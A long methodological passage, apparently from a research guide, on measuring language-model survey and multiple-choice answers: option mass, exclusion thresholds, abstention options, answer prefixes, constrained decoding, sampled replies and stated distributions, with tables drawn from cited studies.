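Without the exclusion rule, Mistral-7B-v0.3 would have been the most uniform model in the study, with a distance of 0.061, but that figure describes only the 2.7% of its output that is a bare number. With it excluded, the most uniform model is the base version of OLMo-2-7B, which has almost the same distance, 0.063, but puts 99.5% of its probability on valid answers. The author lists all the excluded figures, so readers can see what difference the rule made.

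The threshold of 0.10 still affects which models remain. Without an answer prefix, Qwen3-0.6B stays in with only 21% of its probability on valid answers. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed it, along with one of the ten most uniform results. A threshold of 0.90 would have removed three of those ten.

A separate rule excludes anything below 0.0001, where the author considers the ratios numerically meaningless. It removed Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with the answer prefix. When the range was 1 to 5, this model gave "3" a probability of 0.797 as its next token, so its option mass was high. But it almost never stopped after the number, and less than 0.00005 of its probability was on a number with nothing after it. First-token scoring would not have detected this. Counting only replies that end after the number can catch a reply that starts with a digit and turns into something else, but it also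 rejects clear answers such as "3 is my pick".

### What dropping questions does to an average

Excluding questions with a low option mass may seem cautious, but it changes what the average describes. Suppose a survey has 100 questions with the same options. On sixty of them the model has an option mass of 0.98, and B's renormalised share is 50%. The other forty have an option mass of 0.05, and B's share is 90%. There are at least three ways to calculate an overall figure for B:

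| Calculation | B's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 questions | 66% | On a typical question, how much of the letters' probability belongs to B? |
| Average over the sixty with high option mass | 50% | How much belongs to B on the questions that the model usually answers with a letter? |
| Average weighted by option mass | 51% | Of all the replies that begin with a letter, how many begin with B? |

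The first figure is $(60 \times 0.50 + 40 \times 0.90)/100$. The third comes from

$$\frac{60 \times 0.98 \times 0.50 + 40 \times 0.05 \times 0.90}{60 \times 0.98 + 40 \times 0.05} = \frac{31.2}{60.8} \approx 0.51$$

All three calculations are correct. The 66% depends heavily on the ratios from forty difficult questions, where only one reply in twenty starts with an option letter, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that those ratios are meaningful. The 50% is more secure, but it leaves out those forty questions. The 51% is what someone would get by sampling the same number of replies to each question, discarding those that didn't start with a letter, and pooling the rest. It looks like a figure for the whole survey, but the forty difficult questions contribute only about 3% of its weight.

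Publishing the full split of first-token probability is more informative. If the model answered each question equally often, 31% of its replies would begin with B, 30% with another option and 39% with something else. Every row of the table omits the 39%.

The damage from excluding questions depends on which ones are dropped. If the forty questions in the example were a random selection, dropping them would mostly reduce the sample size. But models decline questions on some subjects far more often than on others. If the forty were the ones about abortion and immigration, the 50% would not cover the subjects a reader might care about most.

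The headline figure can also depend on the threshold. If the forty questions had an option mass of 0.30, a minimum of 0.10 would keep them and give an average of 66%, while a minimum of 0.50 would drop them and give 50%. Reporting the result under several thresholds takes little effort and shows how much the figure depends on that choice.

Exclusion can also distort results from written replies. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave models facts about real survey respondents, such as their age and country, and had the models imitate them. One prompt asked for a probability for each answer in a fixed format. On World Values Survey questions, 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to this prompt were refusals or otherwise unreadable, which left 440 readable replies.

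The researchers also predicted each person's answer from what similar people had said, without using a language model. These predictions were 38.8% accurate on the full set of questions and respondents, and 40.0% accurate on the cases that remained for Llama-3.1-8B. The prediction method was the same, so the remaining cases must have been slightly easier to predict.

Another result changed far more. Chen and colleagues calculated how much more strongly group membership, such as a person's country, predicted the models' answers than real people's. They subtracted the share of variation it explained in people's answers from the share it explained in the models' answers, so zero means the two shares match. When Llama-3.1-8B gave single answers, the median over 32 combinations of question and group was 0.030. For the prompt with 85% invalid replies, only one combination had enough data left,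 and its value was 0.376. The researchers mark that row as effectively unusable.

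## Adding "don't know" or "refused" to the options

A listed option such as "D. Refused" lets a model decline with a letter that counts towards the option mass, but Wang and colleagues found that models also decline in their own words. In *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), Rath trained a small model on refusals written as ordinary sentences. The model's replies to multiple-choice questions then contained no answer that Rath's software could extract, even though every question had a lettered "unknown" option.

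The probability of the "Refused" letter is therefore a minimum for how often the model declines. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback gave "Refused" less probability than other models did, and that this probability was about the same as the share of people who chose it. They also added up the probability on the other answer letters, which averaged at least 30% and was notably high for the models trained on human feedback. A low refusal rate is believable for those models because little probability was left for refusals worded differently. For a model near 30%, the probability of "Refused" could leave out most refusals.

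### Keeping the letter in or leaving it out

Once the abstention option has a letter, a researcher has to decide whether to include it in renormalisation. Suppose the options are "A. Support", "B. Oppose" and "C. Refused", and every reply that starts with "I" declines. Here are three invented first-token distributions:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
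| Probability of B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "I" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A's share with C left out | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A's share with C kept in | 56% | 19% | 50% |
| C's share with C kept in | 25% | 75% | 33% |
| Replies that decline | 40% | 80% | 80% |

With C left out, A's share measures how often the model expresses support when it takes a side. This is 75% in every case, even though the model takes a side in 60% of replies in the first case and only 20% in the others. With C kept in, A's share measures how often the reply starts with A when it starts with an option letter. That figure drops when the model moves from A to C, which is useful, but it rises again in the third case because the refusals have moved from C to "I". The second and third models decline equally often, yet C's share is 75% for the second and 33% for the third.

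It makes sense to leave C out when comparing the model with people who gave an opinion, and to keep it in when "unknown" can be the correct answer on a test. Either way, the original probabilities of A, B and C need to appear beside the percentages.

### What happens to "unknown" in distilled small models

Rath's study of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, shows how much the choice can matter. It covers models with 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Each question asks which of two people fits a description, and the third option is a version of "unknown". In 12,148 ambiguous questions, the text gives no reason to pick either person, so "unknown" is correct. In another 12,148, the text settles the answer.

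Each model wrote up to five tokens at a temperature of 0.3, and Rath's software extracted a letter from them. These are written answers, so the study doesn't measure first-token probabilities. Rath compared each distilled model with the original small model and with a control, the same small model trained on the same prompts without the larger model's answers.

The most instructive case is SmolLM2-1.7B after distillation from Gemma-2-9B. These are its results on questions where the text points to the person who doesn't fit the stereotype:

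| | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Names one of the two people | 98.8% | 59.6% |
| Names the stereotyped person, as a share of all answers | 43.9% | 23.8% |
| Names the stereotyped person, as a share of answers that name someone | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| Correct | 54.9% | 35.9% |

In the second row, which includes "unknown" answers, stereotyped answers fell by 20 percentage points. This was mostly because the model started choosing "unknown" on questions that the text answers, rather than because it got better at using the text. In the third row, which includes only answers that name someone, the improvement is under five points. Overall accuracy fell by about a third. The third row is the better measure of stereotyping here, but only the first row shows that the model stopped answering 40% of the questions.

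The questions a model refuses can also change while the total number of refusals stays the same. Rath simulated this by moving refusals between questions in the original model's records at a 5% rate. Comparing the overall share of "unknown" answers detected a change in 10% of the simulations, while comparing answers question by question detected one in 95%.

Such a comparison needs a baseline for random variation. When Rath ran the untrained OLMo-2-1B twice with different random seeds, 27% of its "unknown" answers in one run became stereotyped answers in the other. For Gemma-2-2B, the figure was 0.3%. First-token probabilities avoid this noise.

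#### Option capture

Rath then tried to restore the lost refusals by adding training examples in which the correct reply was the letter for "unknown". This taught the model to choose an abstention option whenever the prompt listed one, which Rath calls option capture.

The test used 2,376 school science questions that all have a correct answer. With four ordinary options, the model trained with 7% of these examples got 75% right, against 76% for the original. When Rath added "Cannot be determined" as a fifth option, the 7% model chose it on 95.4% of the questions and got 4% right. Models trained with 1% to 5% chose it on 63% to 85%, compared with 14% for the original and 3.2% for the control. The trained models could still answer the questions, so choosing "Cannot be determined" did not show that they lacked the knowledge.

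Some small models behave this way without any added training. SmolLM2-360M chose "Cannot be determined" on 93.4% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a harder science test. Rath treats this as an effect of the prompt, but the accuracy figures also fit a model that knew very few of the answers to begin with. With the extra option, it can have answered at most 6.6% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy had fallen by 23 points, so it got at most about 30% right before the option was added, and guessing among four options gives 25%.

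Choosing the letter for "unknown" is also weak evidence of what a model does in free text. When Rath asked the BBQ questions without options, no distilled model refused more than 5.5% of the time. Only 2% to 3% of a model's stereotyped free-text answers were to questions on which it had stopped choosing "unknown".

#### A parsing rule that invents answers

Rath also found a fault in a common way of extracting answer letters from replies. If the usual rules find no answer, some software takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the reply, so a reply beginning "As an AI" counts as a choice of A. In the worst-affected models, this fallback would have produced up to 91% of the extracted answers, nearly all of them A.

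Rath replaced the faulty rule with one that accepts free text only if it matches exactly one of the options, and excluded any model with fewer than half of its replies readable. If someone used the faulty rule on written replies to check a first-token reading that favoured A, the result would also favour A, and the two methods would seem to confirm each other.

### Letters chosen when no option is right

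Without an abstention option, a model that rejects every option has to break the format to say so. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this. Their simplest questions were additions with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and they instructed the model to respond only with A or B. In one version of the prompt they warned the model that the correct answer might be missing, in another they gave no hint, and in a third they told it to choose an option regardless.

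The score is the share of replies that either object to the options or give the correct answer even though it isn't listed. The last column shows accuracy when one of the two options was correct.

| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | Accuracy with a correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.0% | 40.9% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
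| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 88.2% | 39.0% | 55.5% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 30.0% | 12.0% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RLHF | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B could usually pick the right sum, but when both sums were wrong, it still always answered A or B. Its option mass was therefore probably high, and checking it would not have revealed a problem with the reading.

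Góral and colleagues conclude that training on instructions and human preferences can weaken a model's judgement of the options. But the base models' scores may overstate their judgement, because a base model that ignores the instruction and continues with "0" scores a point without judging the options. DeepSeekMath-7B-RLHF was trained on human preferences and still scored 100% in every version, so such training doesn't have to produce forced choices.

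Models fail to object partly because they are told to answer A or B. In four models that Góral and colleagues examined more closely, objections became more common when they removed this demand. Epifantsev and colleagues similarly found that a letter-only instruction suppresses refusals of hazardous questions. Even when the options for a sum were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose one, though Llama 3.1 405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B never did.

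*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that a model may choose a letter in such cases by ranking the options by how wrong they are. If so, a renormalised 80% for B can mean that B is the least wrong option, even when the model would reject B if asked about it alone.

#### When the prompt allows abstention and penalises errors

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, let models abstain. They removed the correct answer from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Their prompt set the score at four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for "ABSTAIN", and included an instruction to abstain if no choice was correct. The models reasoned in writing before answering, and Kim and Jung ran each question three times.

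All nine models still chose wrong options, on 9.9% of questions for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 52.2% for GPT-4.1-nano. Not knowing the answer explains only part of this. The rates ranged from 8.6% for Qwen3-8B to 45.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on questions the model had answered correctly in all three runs with the full list of options. Qwen3-8B's low rate is less certain than the others, because only about 77% of its replies were complete and readable when the correct option was missing.

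In one example, GPT-5-mini answered the original question correctly when 1.581 was among the choices. Without that choice, it worked out that the sum was about 1.58198, noted that the closest choice was 1.618, and chose it.

Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference, but the wording of the prompt mattered more. With an instruction only to abstain if unsure, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 32.5% of the questions it could reliably solve, compared with 9.1% when the prompt included a warning that all the choices might be wrong. A model that has worked out the right answer has no reason to be unsure, so an instruction about uncertainty doesn't work well when that answer is missing from the options.

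First-token scoring usually allows no written reasoning, so Kim and Jung's test without explanations is more relevant here. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a wrong option on 81.6% of questions, up from 16.2% with reasoning. Its accuracy with the full list of options also fell, from 96.5% to 55.4%, so part of the increase came from questions it could no longer solve.

### What a chosen abstention letter means

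A high probability on "Don't know" could reflect uncertainty about the answer, caution about the subject, or a preference for that label or position. The best evidence for distinguishing these causes comes from Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

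Neither the position of "Unknown" nor the word itself explained how often the models chose it. Moving it to the first, second or third place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and replacing the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed it by at most 6.2 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option, rather than genuine uncertainty, can trigger abstention. Their results with random words don't quite establish this, because even a meaningless option can be used to express uncertainty. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A random word would be a stronger test on questions that are easy for the model, where uncertainty would not explain the choice. The four-option science questions come close to this, and the models chose "Unknown" on at most 1% of them.

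As another control, they removed "Unknown" and repeated the questions on which the models had chosen it. The models then got about 66% right, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The models' average on all the problems was higher, at 79%, although most of the abstentions came from the harder of the two problem sets. "Unknown" therefore seems to reflect some real difficulty, but the models also chose it on many problems they could solve.

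Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, turn this kind of control into a measure. A model first answers a factual question or says "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it has to give its best guess. The measure is the difference between two rates of abstention:

$$J = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{answer or guess wrong}) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{answer or guess right})$$

A $J$ of 1 means that the model abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, and 0 means that abstaining is unrelated to error. When allowed to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini abstained on 87.7% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53.2% of those it would have got right, so its $J$ was 0.345. Llama-3-8B-Instruct abstained on 99.8% of all questions, so its abstentions give almost no information about any particular question.

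For a listed option, a researcher can run each question with and without it, and check whether the abstention letter has more probability on the questions that the model gets wrong without it. Opinion questions have no wrong answers, so they need other comparisons. Three changes to the prompt would help to separate the explanations:

| Change | If the cause is uncertainty | If the cause is caution | If the cause is a label or position |
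|---|---|---|---|
| Give the abstention option a different letter and place | little change | little change | probability changes |
| State the answer in the prompt, such as a person's view | probability falls | stays high on sensitive subjects | little change |
| Replace a sensitive subject with a neutral one of similar difficulty | little change | probability falls | little change |

The first change takes little compute with first-token scoring, since a question with five options needs only five runs to put the abstention option under every letter. It is still worth making because Ling and colleagues, who found little effect of position, tested larger models. One of Rath's models, trained with 0.5% of refusal examples, chose "Cannot be determined" on 38.7% of ARC-Challenge questions, where it was the fifth option, but on none of the CommonsenseQA questions, where it was the sixth. Rath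 attributes this to the model not having seen the sixth letter in training. That may not be the whole explanation, because BBQ questions have only three options and the fifth letter would have been new as well. ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA also contain different questions, so only a test that moves the option within the same questions could show how much the letter matters.

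## Other ways to read the answer

If the option letters have too little probability at the first token, a researcher can change the prompt, read the probabilities at a later position, or collect written replies. These methods differ in how much computation they need and whether they still show when a model declines to answer.

| Method | Effect on the next-token distribution | Cost per question | Is declining visible? |
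|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter format instruction | moves probability towards the letters | one pass through the model | partly, as probability outside the letters |
| Answer prefix | gives the distribution at a later position, after words the researcher wrote | one pass | rarely |
| Restricted vocabulary | sets all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest | one pass for a single letter | no, unless the researcher saves the original probabilities |
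| Scoring the whole option text | none, but uses the distribution at every token of each option | at least one pass per option | no, it is mixed with other wordings of the answer |
| Repeated sampling | none at a temperature of 1 | tens or hundreds of replies | yes |
| Classifying the full reply | none | one or more full replies, plus a classifier | yes, if the classifier has a category for it |
| Stated probability | none, but the model uses it to write numbers | one reply of moderate length | only if the format leaves room for it |

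### Stricter instructions

A format instruction can remove most of the probability from a refusal, as the letter-only instruction did on hazardous-knowledge questions. The effect depends on what the model is asked to do. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models adopt personas and label texts, using prompts that left the reply open, partly forced an answer or fully forced one. Models tended to refuse most under the open prompts. When asked to judge offensiveness with those prompts, Llama 2 7B refused 60.9% of the time, Llama 3 8B 54.6% and Gemma 2 9B 39.7%. The prompt wording affected refusal rates less when models judged politeness, and hardly at all when they decided whether one sentence follows from another.

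An instruction can also make the answers less accurate. Cappelletti and colleagues added "Please answer only with" and the list of options to their prompts. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, six of their eight models lost between 11.5 and 29.9 percentage points of accuracy, and the other two improved.

### Answer prefixes

An answer prefix goes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continues it as if it had written the prefix itself. The default prefix in Cappelletti and colleagues' tests was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". If $c$ is the prefix, the researcher reads $P(o \mid x, c)$ instead of $P(o \mid x)$. The result doesn't account for how likely the model was to start with $c$ on its own.

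They tested the prefix on 14 multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the accuracies of first-token scoring on MMLU, with the average gain over all 14:

| Model | MMLU, no prefix | MMLU, with prefix | Average gain, 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 72.1% | 25.9 points |
| Gemma-7B | 45.9% | 52.4% | 14.9 points |
| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 79.7% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 68.4% | 6.0 points |
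| Zephyr-7B | 57.5% | 58.8% | 3.4 points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 66.0% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 69.1% | 2.4 points |
| Ministral-8B | 62.1% | 63.9% | 1.8 points |

The gains weren't universal. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

Cappelletti and colleagues also checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a valid label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prefix raised this from 9.5% to 99.3% of questions on MMLU and from 2.4% to 100% on SciQ. First-token scoring on SciQ was already 97.1% accurate without the prefix, because the correct label was nearly always more probable than the other labels, even when another token was more probable than all of them. This matches the True/False experiment, in which ranking answers by their tiny probabilities still worked well.

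A prefix doesn't guarantee that the model's top token will be an option letter either. With a prefix, Phi-4-14B's top token was a valid label on only 41.2% of MMLU questions. On a test of social situations, Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate of valid top tokens fell slightly, from 56.5% without the prefix to 53.9% with it. The option mass therefore still needs to be checked when a prefix is used.

The prefix seems to help mainly by fixing the format. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested a similar prefix on questions without listed options, and accuracy changed by less than one point in each of three comparisons. Supplying the first token of the correct answer raised accuracy by 12.7 to 20.8 points. The reading-exam forecasts also fit this explanation, because they became more informative once a prefix stopped the model from answering the quoted question first.

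Cappelletti and colleagues didn't measure refusals. A model can still refuse by continuing "my answer is:" with "I don't have one", but the prefix takes up the start of the response, where "As an AI" would usually appear.

### Restricting the vocabulary

Software can restrict a model to the listed options. According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), it does this by masking the invalid tokens at each step and renormalising the rest. If every option is a single letter, this gives the same $q(o)$ as renormalising the letters' probabilities afterwards, so the restriction adds no information about the answer. It does help if the interface applies the mask before listing the top tokens, because the list will then include all the letters, even if refusal text would otherwise have filled it.

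Longer options are different because the software renormalises at every token. With $M_t$ for the total probability of the tokens it allows at step $t$, an option $y$ has the probability

$$P_{\text{restricted}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{M_t}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens of the option before step $t$. Suppose the options are "Very important" and "Not important". The model starts with "Very" with a probability of 0.05 and "Not" with 0.10, but "Not" usually begins "Not something I can answer". After "Very", the next token is "important" with a probability of 0.80. After "Not", it is "important" with a probability of 0.05.

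The full options "Very important" and "Not important" then have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.005, so "Very important" has 89% of their total. Under the restriction, "Not" gets 67% at the first step, and "important" is the only token allowed next. "Not important" therefore gets 67%, mostly from refusals that begin with "Not".

*Constrained Decoding* argues that restricting the final answer generally improves performance because it moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones. This is persuasive when the correct answer is on the list of allowed outputs. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) considers a case where the correct answer may be missing from the list, in which small models choose which software tool to call. Restricting them to a list of tool names prevents malformed output, but it can also remove the reply that no tool is suitable. By the paper's argument, the damage should depend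 on how much probability the model placed outside the list before the restriction. For a survey question, this is the off-option mass, which the researcher should save before restricting the answer.

### Scoring the whole option text

A researcher can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an option's text instead of reading the probability of its letter. This removes any preference for a particular letter and separates options that share a first word. It needs at least one pass through the model per option, which takes little compute for five options but a lot for hundreds. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that a single distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 passes.

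Longer options are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below one. A five-token option with a probability of 0.80 for each token has a total probability of 0.33, so it ranks below a one-token option at 0.40. Using the geometric mean per token reverses the order, because the longer option then scores 0.80 and the shorter one still scores 0.40. Neither rule is correct for every purpose, and the correction proposed by Holtzman and colleagues is a third way to rank the options.

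The probability left over after adding up the options is a poor measure of how often a model declines to answer, because a model that always answers may write "I'd say it's very important", which matches none of the options word for word.

### Sampling and classifying replies

Sampling full replies is the most direct way to find out what a model says, but some settings remove the rarer replies. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compares greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If "A" has a probability of 0.92 and "I", which begins a refusal, has 0.08, these settings never produce "I", and a refusal rate of 8% is measured as zero. To estimate the original distribution, a researcher needs to sample from the whole vocabulary at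 a temperature of 1.

Sampling too few replies can also miss refusals. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reads renormalised probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5 where it can, and otherwise draws ten samples. A model that declines one time in five will show no refusals in about 11% of such sets.

The same paper collects open-ended replies and has GPT-4.1 assign each to one of five categories. Two people checked 100 of them, and GPT-4.1's rating differed from either person's by two points or more on only four. A check like this needs a separate category for refusals, because otherwise a reply such as "I can't take a position" may be rated as neutral.

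#### Early evidence for text answers

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to *My Answer is C*, tested whether written answers are more stable than first-token readings. The researchers gave four models from that period MMLU questions and told them to answer with only a single letter. A small model trained on hand-labelled replies classified the answers, with separate categories for refusals, "I don't know" and "no correct answer".

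For each type of change to a question, they measured the entropy of the answers over several altered versions (lower is more stable):

| Model | Mismatch rate | Typos: first token | Typos: text | Reordered options: first token | Reordered options: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
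| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Text answers were clearly more stable than first-token answers for the three models with high mismatch rates, but not for Mistral. For Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B, text answers also depended less on the position of the options, even when the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe, a method that adjusts for a model's preference for certain letters. Gemma-7B's accuracy was 50.8% using its text answers and 30.2% using its first-token answers.

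Formatting caused some of the gap, because Llama 2 always began with a space token and Gemma often began with "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than those read from the text.

Llama-2-7B showed no position bias in its text answers to MMLU's moral scenarios, but only because it refused every question. The classifier revealed these refusals, but it also needs testing on the kind of survey being studied. The best versions were over 99% accurate on MMLU replies. A version trained on opinion-survey replies was still 97% accurate on MMLU, but its F1 score was only 0.82. That score seems to give rare categories, which can include refusals, as much weight as common ones.

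### Asking for a stated probability

A model can also write a probability for each option in its reply, such as "A: 20%, B: 50%, C: 30%". These numbers can be very different from the probabilities with which the model chooses each option.

Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to pick a destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. In 300 separate replies at a temperature of 1, it chose Chicago O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway otherwise. When asked for a distribution over the 300 airports, it assigned probability to about 34 of them. The single choices are better evidence of what the model would recommend, while the stated distribution more plausibly describes where a group of travellers might go.

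A plausible distribution can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested whether stated distributions were reproducible and found that Llama models of different sizes gave very different ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between sizes was 0.36 to 0.50 (the maximum is 0.69), compared with 0.13 to 0.33 when they changed details of the prompt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models often state too much confidence in their answers, but that their stated opinion distributions are closer to those of real populations than their log probabilities are.

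Refusals stay visible if the model can write freely. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to state probabilities, 85% of its replies were refusals or unreadable. Software that forces the reply into a list of numbers hides the refusals.

### Which methods come closest to people's answers

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods across 32 million simulated survey answers. It tested Llama 3 (3B, 8B and 70B), OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 32B) and Qwen3 (8B and 32B, both with and without reasoning). Each prompt described a real respondent and told the model to predict that person's answer as a political scientist would.

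| Survey | Respondents | Subject | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study 2016 | 4,270 | presidential vote | 3 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study 2017 | 1,976 | party vote | 9 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study 2025 | 6,771 | party vote | 10 |
| American Trends Panel 2021 | 500 | seven questions on social and cultural change | 5-point scale |

The eight methods were:

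- *First-token probabilities*: the ordinary reading.
- *Restricted first token*: the same reading with only the options' tokens allowed.
- *Answer prefix*: a restricted reading after "My answer is".
- *Restricted choice*: the model writes one option in a fixed data format and can't write anything else there.
- *Restricted reasoning*: the model writes its reasoning first, then a restricted choice.
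- *Stated distribution*: the model writes a probability for each option in a fixed format.
- *Open-ended classification*: the model replies freely, then assigns its own reply to an option.
- *Open-ended distribution*: the model replies freely, then turns its reply into a probability for each option.

Ahnert and colleagues scored the methods on how well they predicted individuals' answers, how well they matched the answers of groups such as women or residents of one state, and how little the answers changed when the options appeared in another order or with letters. The table gives each method's gain over first-token probabilities in standard deviations, pooled over the four surveys. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

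| Method | Individuals | Groups | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted first token | 0.75* | −0.03 | 0.46* |
| Answer prefix | 0.42 | 0.67* | 0.01 |
| Restricted choice | 1.54* | 0.85* | 1.18* |
| Restricted reasoning | 1.58* | 1.09* | 1.10* |
| Stated distribution | 1.44* | 1.43* | 0.66* |
| Open-ended classification | 1.44* | 0.88* | 1.38* |
| Open-ended distribution | 1.27* | 1.10* | 0.93* |

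Restricted choice predicted individuals best in all three election surveys, and restricted reasoning was best in the American Trends Panel. Stated distributions came closest to the groups' answers in every survey except the 2025 German one, where open-ended distributions were slightly closer. Written reasoning didn't consistently help, and the open-ended methods took orders of magnitude more computing time than restricted choice.

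Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token probabilities to simulate surveys. Their evidence is strong for the German elections but weaker for the American one, where no method matched the groups significantly better than first-token probabilities by the study's main measure. First-token readings produced more invalid results, which were scored as wrong predictions of individuals, so part of their poor score on individuals reflects failed readings. The group scores excluded any setup with over 10% invalid results.

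Restricted choice does well even though it also limits the model to the options. One difference is that its prompt describes the answer format in advance, whereas "My answer is" appears without prior explanation. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that models may handle such formats better because the formats resemble instruction-tuning tasks.

The study can't show which method best captures a model's own answers, because its models were predicting other people's answers and the goal was to match those people. Even the open-ended methods hide refusals here, because the classification step allows only the survey's options as labels. The model had to assign even a free reply such as "I can't predict how this person voted" to one of those options.

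### What a forced choice measures

An answer prefix and a restricted vocabulary both produce a letter by leaving the model little or no chance to decline. They show which option the model picks when forced to choose, but not what it would say if simply asked.

A little algebra shows when the difference matters. Let $d$ be the share of replies that decline when the model is free to do so, and $s$ the share of the remaining replies that choose B. Suppose that forcing an answer doesn't change the replies that would have chosen an option anyway. With $u$ for the share of B among the replies that would have declined, the forced share is

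$$f = (1 - d)\,s + d\,u$$

The forced share can differ from $s$ by at most $d$, so if the model declines 5% of the time, forcing moves the result by no more than five points. At 70%, most of the forced result comes from $u$, which we can observe only by forcing an answer. This also assumes that forcing doesn't change the choices the model would have made anyway, which is generous. Ahnert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues in which instructions to "take a clear stance" changed the option that models chose.

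Researchers still have good reasons to force a choice. On a knowledge test, they want to measure the model's best guess, and a polite preamble gets in the way. A bias test may measure which of two groups a model favours when it has to decide, because an automated system could require it to choose. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral choice such as "Prefer not to answer" to several tests of social bias. This rarely changed the measured preferences by more than five percentage points, and when the models did commit to an answer, their preferences were close to the forced ones. These results support forced choice for those tests, but the evidence is weaker for questions that a model nearly always declines.

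Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found both benefits and drawbacks in the same experiment. Their paper is also called *Mind the Gap* but is unrelated to the one on spaces. They asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons, which forced choice had hidden.

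Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons made the resulting rankings agree better with forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank the values. Forcing an answer helped build a ranking, but it overstated how often the models had a clear preference.

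### From research question to method

| Research question | Suitable method | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the answer? | letter probabilities after an answer prefix, or a restricted choice | option mass before any restriction |
| What would the model say to a user? | full replies sampled at a temperature of 1, without a format instruction, then classified | rates of refusal, inability statements and abstention |
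| Which option does it favour if it has to choose? | answer prefix or restricted vocabulary, with the options in several orders | declining rate in free replies to the same questions |
| How would a group of people answer? | stated distribution, checked against human data | share of refusals and unreadable replies |
| How would a particular person answer? | restricted choice, checked against human data | the same share |
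| How does it rank long options without labels? | probability of the whole option text | the rule for adjusting for length |

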